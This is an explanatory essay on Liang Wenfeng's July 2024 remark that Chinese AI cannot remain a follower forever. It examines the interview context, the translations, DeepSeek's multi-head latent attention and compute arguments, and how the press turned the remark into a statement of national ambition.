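# Liang Wenfeng's remark that Chinese AI cannot remain a follower forever

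## What exactly did Liang Wenfeng say, and when?

Liang Wenfeng is the founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In July 2024 he told Waves (暗涌), a sub-brand of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever. A follower, in his sense, builds on models and methods that others have invented. Half a year later DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, and news media around the world repeated the remark as a statement of national ambition. In the interview, the remark opens his answer to a question about company strategy, and he sounds much less confident in the sentences that follow.

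Liang grew up in Guangdong province, the son of a primary school teacher, and studied electronic engineering and AI at Zhejiang University. He tried machine learning in one field after another until it worked in finance. With two university classmates he set up High-Flyer (幻方, sometimes Huanfang in English), a quantitative fund, which leaves its trading decisions to computer models. Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, reported that the fund's size was over 100 billion yuan in 2021 and described the two supercomputers it had built. The first cost about 200 million yuan and held 1,100 graphics processors; the second cost 1 billion yuan and held about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Few Chinese companies owned that many high-end chips, according to Fortune (2025), and the stockpile proved critical once the United States restricted their sale to China.

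High-Flyer turned its AI research into a separate company, DeepSeek, in 2023. Its stated goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work people can do. In May 2024, DeepSeek released DeepSeek V2, an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. The company charged one yuan per million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), about a seventh of what Meta's Llama 3 70B cost and a seventieth of what OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo cost. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba cut their own prices in response, and Waves went back to Liang to ask how the price war had started.

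### The two interviews

Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile from January 2025, reports that Liang had given only two media interviews, both to Waves. Yu Lili (于丽丽) wrote them and Liu Jing (刘旌) edited them. They appeared on 23 May 2023 and 17 July 2024. English versions also call the outlet An Yong, DarkWaves or Undercurrent, so readers can mistake the two interviews for four or five.

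The follower remark comes only from the 2024 interview. The 2023 text doesn't include it, even in paraphrase, and Liang hardly compares China with the United States there. He does describe something like following, but without complaint. He said that because OpenAI was leading the way and the papers and code were public, both big companies and startups in China would have their own large language models by the next year at the latest.

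The closest Liang came to this remark in 2023 was a distinction he drew between replication and research. He told Yu that a lab that only wants to replicate can work from published papers and open code, and needs just a few training runs or some fine-tuning of an existing model. Research requires many kinds of experiments and comparisons, and therefore more computing power and better people. This resembles the contrast between imitation and originality that he drew a year later, but in 2023 he was explaining one lab's costs, and the reason he gave for paying them was curiosity. He wanted to test the conjecture that human thought is fundamentally a language process, and that AGI might therefore emerge from language models. He compared buying the chips to buying a piano because you can afford it and have people who are eager to play. When pressed for a commercial reason, he said there probably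 wasn't one.

Liang said in 2023 that innovation is expensive and wasteful, so it can happen only once an economy is sufficiently developed. In 2024 he returned to this idea and applied it to China by name, saying that the country and its technology giants were now rich enough but lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people.

### The sentence and the question before it

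By the middle of the 2024 interview, Waves had been pressing Liang for some time on how DeepSeek could survive as a business. The interviewer had asked whether pure research was an extravagant choice in China, what would protect the company if competitors copied the innovations it published, and what Liang thought of Zhu Xiaohu, a venture investor who wanted AI companies to make money right away. Liang made the remark in reply to the interviewer's next question, which was what "bigger thing" DeepSeek was betting on, given that a technical lead rarely gives anyone an absolute advantage in large models.

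Liang replied: 我们看到的是中国AI不可能永远处在跟随的位置. The opening words, 我们看到的是, mean "what we see is". The rest is the famous part.

| Chinese | Pronunciation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 中国AI | Zhōngguó AI | Chinese AI |
| 不可能 | bù kěnéng | not possible, cannot |
| 永远 | yǒngyuǎn | forever |
| 处在 | chǔzài | be situated in, occupy |
| 跟随 | gēnsuí | follow, go along behind |
| 的 | de | particle joining "follow" to the noun after it |
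| 位置 | wèizhi | position, place |

Word for word, then: "Chinese AI not-possible forever occupy follow-position."

Waves also uses 跟随 ("follow") in its introduction to the interview, to describe the conventional wisdom of the Chinese industry. According to this view, somebody will build the next generation of models within a few months anyway, so a Chinese company need only follow and make good applications. Most of DeepSeek's competitors had adopted some version of this respectable business strategy, and Liang was explaining why his company had not.

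### A warning with a condition in it

Liang added that people often say Chinese AI is a year or two behind American AI, but that the real gap is between originality and imitation. If this does not change, he said, China will always be a follower, so some exploration is unavoidable.

Liang seems at first to contradict himself. He says that Chinese AI cannot follow forever, but also that it will if nothing changes. The contradiction is sharper in the Chinese than in most English versions because the same word, 永远 ("forever"), is first negated in 不可能永远 ("cannot forever") and then affirmed in 永远只能 ("forever can only").

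It seems more natural to take Liang's "cannot go on forever" to mean that following is a bad state and that getting out of it will take some effort. A doctor means much the same when he tells a patient that he can't go on sleeping four hours a night, even though the patient may do so for years. Taken literally, the remark would be a prediction that the gap will change, since permanent following is impossible and an unchanged gap would mean permanent following. But after 所以 ("so"), Liang said that there was exploring to be done and no escaping it (逃不掉), which would be a strange thing to add if the change were coming regardless.

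On that reading, Liang was warning that China will remain a follower unless its companies begin to do original work. He did not predict victory. He gave no date, and a country can stop following others without overtaking them. A few answers earlier, he had said that V2 was quite ordinary among the innovations made every day in the United States, and that it surprised Silicon Valley because it came from a Chinese company.

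The remark isn't a vow either. Its subject is Chinese AI, and "we" are only the people who see its situation. At the end of the same answer, after some remarks on Nvidia and Chinese chipmakers, he said that China needed someone (有人) to stand at the technical frontier. Given the question, he surely had DeepSeek in mind among others, but the question was about a bet, which can be lost.

The editors at Waves used the contrast between originality and imitation as the heading for this part of the interview, so they seem to have found it more striking than the line about following.

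### The free-riding answer

People often quote the remark alongside another, that China should become a contributor to technical progress and stop free-riding. Liang did say this, but in an earlier answer, after Waves said that the internet era had left most people believing that America was good at technical innovation and China at applications. He replied that as its economy developed, China should gradually (逐步) become a contributor instead of hitching a ride all the time (一直搭便车). Five more questions and answers come between this reply and the follower remark.

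Telangana Today, an Indian newspaper, for example, runs the two together. Its profile reports Liang's view that China should be making its own contributions after decades of relying on Western innovation, then goes straight to the quotation about following. The ideas are closely related, so joining them doesn't greatly distort what he thinks. But it drops the word "gradually", and with it the slow economic process he was describing. It also leaves out the question about DeepSeek's bet, so a reader takes the follower remark for part of a speech about the nation.

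In both sentences, Liang objects to permanence, using 一直 ("all along, continuously") for free-riding and 永远 ("forever") for following. He did not object to China borrowing when it was poorer, and said in a later answer that the old habit had to do with the country's circumstances at the time.

### What the translators did with it

At least four English versions of the 2024 interview are in circulation. *Deepseek* is an annotated translation from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. The China Academy's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025) carries the headline "We're done following", which Liang never said in the interview. Cosmia Nebula translated both the 2023 and the 2024 conversations. *Unveiling DeepSeek*, which a user of the code-sharing site GitHub posted in February 2025, includes an unsigned translation, Yu (2024).

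| Chinese | ChinaTalk | The China Academy | Yu, tr. Nebula | Yu, GitHub text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 不可能永远处在跟随的位置 | can't be in the position of following forever | cannot remain a follower forever | can't stay a follower forever | cannot remain in the follower position forever |
| 一直搭便车 | freeriding | continuing to ride on the coattails of others | a free-rider | always being a free rider |
| 拿来主义 | indiscriminate borrowing | tendency to adopt existing technologies | yoinkism | habit of simply adopting others' ideas |

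The translations all render 不可能 as "can't" or "cannot", which is right. But the English word can also express refusal, as in "We cannot accept this", and a reader who expects defiance from a Chinese founder may hear it here. 不可能 is about what is possible. If Liang had wanted to say that China must not follow or refused to follow, he could have used more direct Chinese words.

跟随的位置 describes a position, which a company or a country can leave. ChinaTalk and the GitHub text keep the idea of a position, while the other two call China "a follower". The difference is small, and the shorter wording makes the better quotation. But when Liang reached the condition, he switched to a noun for a person, 追随者 ("follower"). In Chinese he moves from the position China holds to what it will be if it stays there, and the shorter versions lose that step.

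搭便车 literally means to catch a convenient ride, and it is also the ordinary Chinese term for free-riding. "Freeriding" is therefore exact, though ChinaTalk omits "all the time". "Coattails" implies following a particular person, which the Chinese does not. The translations also differ on Liang's statement that China 要 become a contributor, where 要 can mean "should", "must" or "needs to". ChinaTalk and Nebula use "should", while The China Academy and the GitHub text use the stronger "must".

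The translations differ most on 拿来主义, literally "take-ism", a habit Liang attributed to China's earlier circumstances. Nebula translates it as "yoinkism" and notes that the writer Lu Xun coined the term as a joke, meaning roughly that you should take a useful idea without worrying about where it came from. ChinaTalk's "indiscriminate borrowing" turns it into a criticism. The China Academy uses a neutral phrase about adopting existing technologies, so its readers can't tell that Liang used a colourful word.

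None of the four can show that Liang said two of the key words in English. He used the Chinese 差距 for the gap of a year or two that people usually talk about, and the English "gap" for the real one. He also used the English word "follow" when he said that most Chinese companies were used to following, and again when he said that engineers found it satisfying when others followed their work. Little can be concluded from the English itself, since he also said "scale up", "know-how", "team" and "idea" in English, as many Chinese engineers do. But the second use of "follow" shows that he did not think following was shameful in itself, and that he hoped others would follow DeepSeek.

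### When the sentence reached English

ChinaTalk published its English translation of the interview on 27 November 2024, according to the list of articles on its *DeepSeek* page, and a second piece in the same series followed on 9 December. The translation had been online for nearly two months when the full R1 was released in January 2025. The China Academy published its version a week after that release, on 27 January. In the first lines of ChinaTalk's introduction, the editors mentioned DeepSeek's "latest R1 model", which readers could mistake for the full R1, but further down they named the model as R1-Lite-Preview, an early trial version.

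## Why did Liang think China could not go on following?

Liang gave his argument in pieces, in answers about prices, investors and hiring. It began with a complaint about how Chinese companies had obtained their technology.

His example was Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years (often quoted as 18 months). During the thirty-odd years of the IT boom, he said, China had taken almost no part in real technical innovation. He said it had got used to lying at home for 18 months until better hardware and software came out. He thought Chinese companies were now taking the same approach to the scaling law, the finding that language models improve predictably as developers increase model size, training data and the computing power used for training.

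Transistors shrank because engineers kept finding ways to shrink them, and models grew because researchers worked out how to train bigger ones. Liang credited this progress to generations of work by a Western-led technical community. He said Chinese companies had overlooked that work because they had not been part of it.

This argument about fairness would not persuade an investor concerned only with returns, since free riders do well as long as someone else pays. But Liang also thought that following hurt the followers themselves, because they need more compute and learn things late.

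### Four times the compute

Waves asked why DeepSeek had redesigned its model when most Chinese companies copied the structure of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Liang said that copying Llama made sense for a company that wanted to release an application quickly. But he estimated that Llama was two generations behind the best foreign work in training efficiency and running costs. Followers could not copy OpenAI's methods because OpenAI kept them secret.

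He then estimated the gap between the best Chinese and the best foreign work. Chinese labs were perhaps a factor of two behind in model structure and training dynamics (how a model learns over the course of training), so they needed twice the compute for the same result. They were perhaps another factor of two behind in data efficiency (how much a model learns from a given amount of text), which meant twice the data and again twice the compute. Together, the two gaps meant they needed four times the compute.

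Multiplying the two gaps is reasonable because the compute for a training run is roughly the work per token times the number of tokens. If one gap doubles the work per token and the other doubles the number of tokens, the total is four times as large. The Chinese wording, 多消耗4倍算力, could literally mean four times *more*, which would be five times as much, but Liang multiplied two by two, so he meant four times as much.

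The two figures behind the fourfold gap are uncertain. Liang called them estimates, qualified both with 可能 ("perhaps") and offered no measurements. Outsiders could hardly check them, because the comparison depends on training figures that the leading American labs did not publish. The gap is best treated as an informed guess by someone who trained models for a living.

If the guess was roughly right, a Chinese lab would need 10,000 chips to do what a foreign lab did with 2,500. A rich company could normally just buy more chips, but Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, and that the ban on shipments of advanced chips was. US export controls restricted the chips that a less efficient lab would need more of. A company that can't get four times as many chips has to find methods that need fewer. This seems to me the most persuasive part of his case, because it doesn't depend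 on national pride.

### Second-hand information

Liang's other reason was that followers know less about where technology is heading. He said Nvidia's lead came from the whole Western technical community and industry working together, and that they could see the next generation of technology coming and had a roadmap. Many Chinese chips failed to develop, he said, because their makers lacked such a community and got only second-hand information (第二手消息).

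He did not elaborate, but the mechanism is easy to infer. A chip takes years to design, so its designers have to guess what models will need when it is ready. Nvidia can ask the labs building those models, but a Chinese designer whose customers all copy last year's Llama can learn only what that model needed. On this account, a Chinese lab at the frontier would help even companies that never use its models, which is why Liang could say that China needed *someone* there without saying that every company should be.

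DeepSeek later did supply information of this kind. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which Liang co-authored, describes how DeepSeek trained V2's successor on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and what the company wanted from future hardware. The team presented the paper at a conference in Tokyo, so Nvidia could read it too.

### What original work looked like

The interview's main example of original work is multi-head latent attention (MLA), a new design for the part of a language model that retrieves information from earlier text.

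A model writes one token at a time. For every token, it computes two lists of numbers, a key that works like a label and a value that holds the content behind it. To write the next token, the model forms a query, compares it with the keys of all the earlier tokens, and mixes their values according to how well each key matches the query. Many units, called heads, do this in parallel. Since the old keys and values don't change, the model stores them in memory, in the key-value cache, instead of computing them again.

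The cache gets very big. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) gives its size per token as 2 × heads × numbers per head × layers. With V2's 128 heads, 128 numbers per head and 60 layers, ordinary attention would store 1,966,080 numbers for each token, or nearly 4 megabytes. For a text of about 130,000 tokens, *Multi-Head Latent Attention* (Chugh) puts the total at roughly 500 gigabytes. The chip also has to reread the cache for every new token, so memory speed limits the model before calculation speed does.

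Other developers had already shrunk the cache by letting several heads share keys and values. Llama 3.1 does this, but according to Wang and Kantarcioglu it loses some quality as a result. DeepSeek's method, MLA, instead compresses the keys and values of all the heads into a single list of 512 numbers, the latent vector, and stores that. During training the model learns how to compress them and how to recover what each head needs.

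Recovering every old key at every step would waste much of the gain, but the model doesn't need to. If *c* is a stored compressed vector and *U* is the matrix that turns it into a key, the dot product of a query *q* with that key is *q*·(*Uc*), which equals (*U*ᵀ*q*)·*c*. The model can therefore transform the query once and compare it directly with the compressed vectors. A similar step handles the values.

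Models usually encode a token's position by rotating its key by an amount that depends on that position, but this rotation comes between the matrices that the algebra is supposed to merge and prevents the merge. DeepSeek solved this by storing the position separately, in an extra key of 64 numbers that all heads share. Each layer then stores 576 numbers per token, less than 2% of the 32,768 that ordinary attention would store.

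Published figures for the saving are smaller. Waves reported that MLA cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of ordinary attention's, without explaining the calculation. The DeepSeek-V2 paper reports a 93.3% reduction, which leaves 6.7%. *How DeepSeek Rewrote the Transformer [MLA]*, a set of technical notes, says the method behind that number isn't fully explained. The paper's baseline was DeepSeek 67B, an older model whose heads already shared keys and values, so its figure and the 2% measure different things.

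Zhao and colleagues compared V3, which also uses MLA, with two models that rely on sharing. The first two rows below come from the formulas above, assuming two bytes per number.

| Model | Cache per token |
|---|---|
| V2's dimensions with ordinary attention | 3,932 KB |
| DeepSeek V2 with MLA | 69 KB |
| DeepSeek V3 with MLA | 70 KB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 328 KB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB |

These models differ in size and depth as well as in attention, so the table isn't a clean test of MLA. Still, Qwen needs more than four times as much cache as V3, even though it is far smaller.

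V2 was cheap partly because of MLA and partly because it used a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through a small part of the network. V2 has 236 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 21 billion of them for any one token. According to Zhao and colleagues, training it took 155 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek adapted the existing mixture-of-experts design by dividing the experts more finely and keeping some of them always switched on.

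Work can be "original" in Liang's sense and still build on earlier work. MLA modifies multi-head attention, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, but it was a new method that others adopted. Raschka judges it harder to implement than sharing but better at preserving quality for the same saving in memory. As late as November 2026, *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) described a way to store MLA's cache in four-bit numbers. DeepSeek reported that MLA performed better than ordinary attention, which is odd because MLA discards information. Wang and Kantarcioglu suspect that its separate treatment of position explains the result, but they found no published experiment that isolates the effect.

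### Confidence, people and money

Waves had heard that MLA began as one young researcher's personal interest. Liang said the researcher was summarising how attention designs had changed over the years when he suddenly thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek put together a team, which spent several months getting it to work. An AI researcher told Waves that such an idea would normally be dropped when it came up for a decision, because most people lacked the confidence to try it.

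Liang said that when ChatGPT came out, everyone in China, from investors to the big technology companies, thought the gap was too large and settled for applications. He thought China had the money, judging by the profits of ByteDance and Tencent, but lacked confidence and a way to organise talented people.

Liang used DeepSeek as his example of how to stop following. It didn't assign roles in advance. Anyone with an idea could use the training cluster without approval and recruit willing colleagues, and management moved resources towards an idea once it showed promise. The V2 team consisted mostly of new graduates, doctoral students on internships and people a few years out of university, and none of them had come back from overseas. Liang granted that the world's top 50 people in the field might not be in China, but thought DeepSeek could perhaps train such people itself.

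The claim about money is too simple. American AI start-ups raised $97 billion in 2024, according to Fortune (2025), while a Chinese founder without a hedge fund behind him might have struggled to raise capital. Lu Zhiwu, a professor who advised one start-up, complained that investors always asked him how he would make money and beat the big companies. Liang himself counted investors among the people who lacked confidence, and that can leave founders short of capital. *Chinese VCs Whiffed on DeepSeek. Do They Still Matter?* (Sixth Tone, 2025), an essay by an investor, argued that venture funding might even have ruined DeepSeek by pushing it towards user growth and revenue.

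Liang's argument is stronger when applied to the big tech companies, which had the money but mostly chose not to spend it on original research. He observed that if more investment always produced more innovation, big companies would already have all the innovation. This shows that money isn't enough, but not that a lab can do without it. DeepSeek itself had spent heavily on chips before the chip export ban.

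### Why give it away?

Publishing the results may seem an odd way to stop being a follower, since it lets everyone else follow you. Waves raised this concern, asking whether competitors would quickly copy MLA.

Liang said that secrecy gives only temporary protection when a technology is changing fast, and that even OpenAI's could not stop others from catching up. DeepSeek lost nothing essential by publishing, because it kept its team and the know-how and habits they had built up through their work. Publishing also earned the company respect and attracted researchers, who like to see others build on their ideas. He added that DeepSeek would not go closed source, because having a strong technical ecosystem came first.

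Publication matters to the rest of Liang's argument. If Chinese companies suffer from second-hand information, a Chinese lab that reaches the frontier without publishing its work does not help them. The lab would also still be drawing on shared knowledge without adding to it.

Liang argued that secrets don't last, so hiding them is pointless, but also that copying takes long enough for a leader to stay ahead. These claims are in tension, and later in the interview he reconciled them using the example of Nvidia, whose graphics cards in theory contain no secrets. A rival could copy one, but would need time to assemble a team and catch up with the next generation. This is a good reply, though relying on a team has a weakness, since its members can resign.

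### The case for following

The interviewer had a strong case for following. A company that designs its own architecture has no path to follow and pays for many failures that a company can avoid by waiting a few months. The price war had just shown that a technical lead might be worth little. ByteDance cut its flagship model to DeepSeek's price, even though Liang believed that the big companies' costs were much higher than his own. If he was right, a rich rival had eliminated DeepSeek's price advantage by accepting losses, without copying anything.

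Zhu Xiaohu (Allen Zhu) was the best-known investor on this side. He attributed the funding of model companies to a fear of missing out, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese venture capitalist Allen Zhu steers clear of mainland tech firms’ AI*. People who built models had similar worries. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the model company 01.AI, said in March 2024 that too many model start-ups chased breakthroughs and neglected the business, Fortune (2024) reported.

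Liang called Zhu's position consistent but better suited to companies that want to make money fast. He added that America's most profitable companies were high-tech firms that had built up their technology over a long time. This is a weak reply, because looking only at today's most profitable companies leaves out the firms that patiently built up technology and then went bankrupt.

Liang's answer was no better when Waves pointed out that technical leads don't last and that companies have a limited window for turning them into products. He said that the old business patterns might not hold, and that judging AI by the logic of the internet was like discussing General Electric and Coca-Cola when Tencent was starting out. That may be right, but new patterns wouldn't necessarily favour research labs. When the interviewer asked what bigger thing DeepSeek was betting on, Liang gave his famous answer,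 which was about China rather than the company. He explained why China would benefit if somebody did this work, but not how the company doing it would make money.

Zhu and Liang can both be right, since Zhu was advising companies and Liang was talking about a country. Most companies may do best by following, provided that somebody leads. In spring 2025 Zhu called it a waste of resources for start-ups to train their own foundation models and told them to use open ones such as DeepSeek's, according to TMTPost's *Chinese Venture Capitalist Calls AI Applications "Shell Wrappers," Urges Startups to Avoid* (2025). He also noted that DeepSeek's openness had let Tencent adopt its work quickly. His advice was sound for the start-ups, but it depended on Liang having trained his own models.

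Liang has a harder time answering the argument that China as a whole should follow. Huang Ping, a scholar of innovation in Shenzhen, made that argument in a September 2025 piece that Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question* translates. Huang argued that China is weak at going "from 0 to 1", or creating something new, and strong at going "from 1 to 10", or improving and selling it. He concluded that China should aim not to lose, keep pace in the most urgent technologies and avoid spending too much on basic research, whose results nobody can keep to themselves. Liang's point about second-hand information partly answers this, since a published result doesn't include the know-how of the people who produced it. Huang's own history of the competition also fits poorly with his advice, because he dates its latest stage from DeepSeek V2 and credits the model's new architecture. But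 not everyone counts DeepSeek as a case of 0 to 1. Mu-ming Poo, in an interview that CSET's *Mu-ming Poo* translates, took its success as an example of China's long-standing talent for putting new technology to wide practical use.

Huang traced the weakness to a tradition of learning for practical ends. Liang thought it was a habit from one stage of economic growth and would pass. He remembered parents in 1990s Guangdong coming to his family's home and saying that studying was useless because people could make so much money without it. He said they had since changed their minds, now that money was harder to make. Liang concluded that attitudes would change once society let people who did difficult, original work become rich and famous.

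## How did the remark become a statement of national ambition?

For half a year, Liang's remark was just one line in a long interview that began with questions about a price war. Then DeepSeek became world news in January 2025, and reporters who wanted to quote its founder had few other statements to choose from.

On Monday 20 January, Liang spoke at a symposium in Beijing where Premier Li Qiang was collecting opinions on a draft of the government's work report. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, "with little fanfare", according to *DeepSeek's success challenges assumptions about Chinese tech companies* (Sun and Zhang, 2025). The organisers must have invited Liang before R1 made him famous, and he was one of many guests, from fields including health and sport.

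Within days, DeepSeek's app was the top free iPhone app in both China and the United States. On 27 January investors sold American technology shares. Nvidia fell 18% and lost $589 billion in market value, though its shares rose about 9% the next day, according to Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Most foreign readers first heard of Liang that week. The American investor Marc Andreessen spoke of a "Sputnik moment", as Lazarus reported in *How DeepSeek's millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek* (2025). One Chinese commentator, whom Sun and Zhang cite, compared the release to the attack on Pearl Harbor. Both comparisons treat a company's product as one country's move against another.

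Liang gave no new interview to correct the impression. Impostors took advantage of his silence, and on 31 January DeepSeek warned that an account in his name on X was fake, according to ChainCatcher's *DeepSeek Reminder* (2025). Journalists went back to what he had told Waves, so an answer he gave in the summer of 2024, after V2's release, reached readers as if it were his comment on R1.

### One sentence, several versions

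Three English versions came out on 27 and 28 January. *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek* (Zhao, 2025) introduced Liang to the foreign audience of CGTN, part of China's state broadcaster. The China Academy published its translation, and Reuters its profile. Other versions soon followed, including *Who Is Behind DeepSeek?* (2025), a profile reposted by Noire TV Network, and one in the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (2025).

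| Version | Wording | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Liang, literally | Chinese AI cannot forever occupy the position of following | |
| Zhao, for CGTN | China "cannot remain a follower in AI forever" | A country replaces a field of work |
| Reuters, in summary | The industry cannot forever follow the United States | Names the leader |
| The China Academy, headline | "We're done following" | A warning becomes an announcement |
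| Noire TV Network | China will "always be a follower" unless it closes a "one- or two-year gap" | Gives the wrong condition |
| Xinmin Weekly | Liang's own words, with an exclamation mark | Louder |

CGTN's version is more careful than its summary suggests. Zhao printed Liang's whole answer in Chinese and English, including the warning and the credit Liang gave to Western engineers. But Zhao left out the question Liang was answering, which was about DeepSeek's bet. Without that question, and under a heading about China's role in AI, Liang seems to be stating a doctrine about his country unprompted.

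Reuters had grounds for naming the United States, since Liang did so in his next sentence. But he mentioned it only to dismiss the usual talk of a gap of a year or two. A reader who thinks the remark is about following the United States will naturally ask how many months behind China is, which is the measure Liang was rejecting.

The profile on Noire TV Network makes this mistake outright. A country could close a two-year gap by copying faster and still fail Liang's test of originality.

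The China Academy's headline departs further from the interview than any other version. It implies that China has stopped following, which Liang could hardly have believed while warning against following. The editor's note above the translation similarly announces an "Eastern-led revolution" and credits R1 to China rather than to DeepSeek. In the interview itself, Liang estimated how far behind Chinese labs still were.

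The remark's tone also changed in Chinese coverage, where no translation was involved. Xinmin Weekly wrote that Liang had "shouted" (喊出) the sentence, and took it to apply to all Chinese companies after decades of following and imitating the West. It named the founders of the drone maker DJI and the robot maker Unitree as his fellow pioneers. It also described DeepSeek's aim as breaking the monopoly of the international giants, which is not how Liang described it to Waves. But the article was sober about R1, saying that a model about as good as OpenAI's latest was far from surpassing OpenAI and that the real test would be to release the next generation first.

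Accurate wording didn't always preserve the remark's meaning. Telangana Today used ChinaTalk's exact translation of the sentence in a headline, then followed it with a line about American fears that a Chinese start-up had caught up. In South Korea, Asia Business Daily's *"Stop Fare Evasion Now," Criticized by China* quoted both the remark and its condition correctly, but its English headline rendered free-riding as fare evasion, probably because the Korean word for free-riding, 무임승차, also means travelling without a ticket.

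In August 2026, AI Magazine (2026) was still quoting the remark, but said that Liang had made it to "Chinese state media". Its English wording is identical to Zhao's translation for CGTN, so somebody most likely found the quotation there and mistakenly assumed that the broadcaster had conducted the interview. The mistake matters because a founder who says such a thing to state media may be reciting a line, while Liang was answering a business reporter who doubted that his company could make money.

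### Xi Jinping on following

The mistake was easy to make because the remark sounds like what President Xi Jinping had been saying for more than a decade. In *在中国科学院第十七次院士大会、中国工程院第十二次院士大会上的讲话* (2014), a speech to the Chinese academies of sciences and engineering, Xi repeated a warning he had first given in March 2013. He said China could not always dress up its own tomorrow in other people's yesterday, let alone be a technological vassal of other countries, 永远跟在别人的后面亦步亦趋 ("forever following behind others, step for step"). He said it had no choice but to pursue independent innovation (自主创新). More than 1,300 academicians attended the conference, according to Xinhua's *Xi insists independent innovation in science, technology* (2014).

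Liang's remark and this passage share the word 永远 ("forever") and the character 跟 ("follow"). Both men also complained of a lack of originality. Xi said that China's capacity for original work (原创力) was still weak, and Liang said that the real gap was between originality (原创) and imitation.

But Xi said 不能 where Liang said 不可能. In Xi's sentence, 不能 means "must not", and he was telling the country's scientists what to do. Both words can become "cannot" in English, so even an accurate translation can make Liang sound like Xi.

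Xi and Liang used similar words but had different reasons. Xi wanted core technologies in Chinese hands because he thought that economic and military security depended on them, and he reminded his audience that backward technology was one root of China's defeats in modern history. He saw a follower as a dependant whom stronger countries can push around, while Liang saw one as a free rider who owes other people something. Xi also called the socialist system's ability to concentrate resources on big tasks a "magic weapon" (法宝), whereas Liang ran his lab from the bottom up.

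In the same speech, Xi said that independent innovation did not mean working behind closed doors or refusing to learn from others, and he called for more scientific exchange with foreign countries. Liang's praise of Western engineers is therefore not a sign of dissent.

The resemblance shows that Liang was voicing a familiar Chinese worry, and it explains why a state broadcaster could print his answer in full. It doesn't show that he took the thought from Xi or that anyone asked him to express it. "Follow" and "forever" are ordinary words that are hard to avoid when making this complaint in Chinese. Borrowing would be more plausible if Liang had used a distinctive official phrase such as "independent innovation" or "technological vassal", but his answer contains neither.

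His later meetings with the country's leaders are also weak evidence that Liang was speaking for the government in July 2024. In February 2025 he sat among other technology bosses at a summit that Xi convened. Fortune reported that many observers saw this as an implicit endorsement of DeepSeek, but it would have been an endorsement of the company, seven months after the interview. The Economist's *Flying high* describes how state media claimed DeepSeek as a national asset, but also cites an investment analyst who observed that the company had not come out of a state company or a government-backed institute. Liang had also avoided China's state-dominated venture capital.

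### Was he speaking for China?

There is a good case for reading the remark as a statement of national ambition, even without the headlines. The interviewer had asked about a company, but Liang chose to talk about China. He wanted a Chinese counterpart to the technical community behind Nvidia, and he expected China's economy to rely more on difficult technical innovation as its industries changed. ChinaTalk noted a "stark shift in tone" from the 2023 interview, with Liang placing more emphasis on proving to Chinese engineers that a domestic team could do such work. According to Lazarus, people who knew Liang said he had once expressed a wish to earn the respect of the American-dominated tech world.

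However, people want respect from colleagues as well as rivals, and most of what Liang said fits colleagues better. He told Waves that taking part in a global wave of innovation mattered most. He said that with V2, a Chinese company had joined the Americans' game as a contributor. Asked how he thought about competition, he said he mostly considered whether something would make society more efficient, and that dwelling on the temporary phases in between could be confusing. His stated goal was AGI, and he didn't say that China had to get there first.

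ChinaTalk's editors also noted that DeepSeek's mission statement doesn't mention safety, competition, or the stakes for humanity, only "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity". A slogan's omissions are weak evidence, but a company that saw itself as a national champion could easily have said so there.

Liang seems to have talked in much the same way two years later. He opens the 2026 investor transcript by saying that the founders began with great goodwill towards the world and thought their work would be useful to humanity. The transcript appears in Gelonghui's *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* relays a report by Yicai, a state-owned outlet, that Liang also told the meeting DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open. He opened with humanity even though, in China, patriotism would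 also have served a founder who wanted to sound high-minded to investors.

The media scholar Wanning Sun went further, arguing that nobody who listened to Liang would take him for a "poster child" of nation-building, because he was challenging China's own AI companies (Sun 2025). Sun quoted his warning that China would always be a follower but not the famous sentence before it, and without that sentence the passage reads like a complaint about an industry's habits. Sun is right that Liang was challenging Chinese companies, but he could still have had a national motive, since people who care about their country's standing often complain about its companies. Xi criticized Chinese science in 2014 out of the same concern.

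Publishing the models also doesn't settle whether Liang puts the common good before national advantage, because an open release can serve both. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) says Beijing heavily promotes open models as a way to spread Chinese AI around the world.

On balance, Liang was ambitious for China and wanted it to do its share of the work that others had started. "National ambition" is a fair description of that, as long as readers don't take it to mean a plan to defeat the United States or a message from the state. The press versions of January 2025 encouraged both interpretations.

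### The remark in the AI race

American writers were already telling a story about the United States and China racing to build the most powerful AI, and Liang fit into it. Lazarus wrote that Liang believed research had let DeepSeek catch up with American innovation and gain a competitive edge. Liang had not claimed that much in the interview. Lazarus also quoted his complaint that China's tech industry had cared only about money for thirty years, but the industry's name, in square brackets, replaced the word "we", with which Liang had included himself.

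AI Magazine printed the remark on the same page as President Trump's description of R1 as a wake-up call for American industry. The two quotations read like an exchange between rivals, although Liang had spoken six months before R1 was released.

Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, suspected that Beijing was sending a message through R1. He said in *How China's 'AI heroes' overcame US curbs to stun Silicon Valley* that R1's timing and messaging suited a government that wanted the world to think export controls didn't work. That may be true of R1, but the interview would make poor propaganda for that purpose because Liang said in it that bans on advanced chips were DeepSeek's problem.

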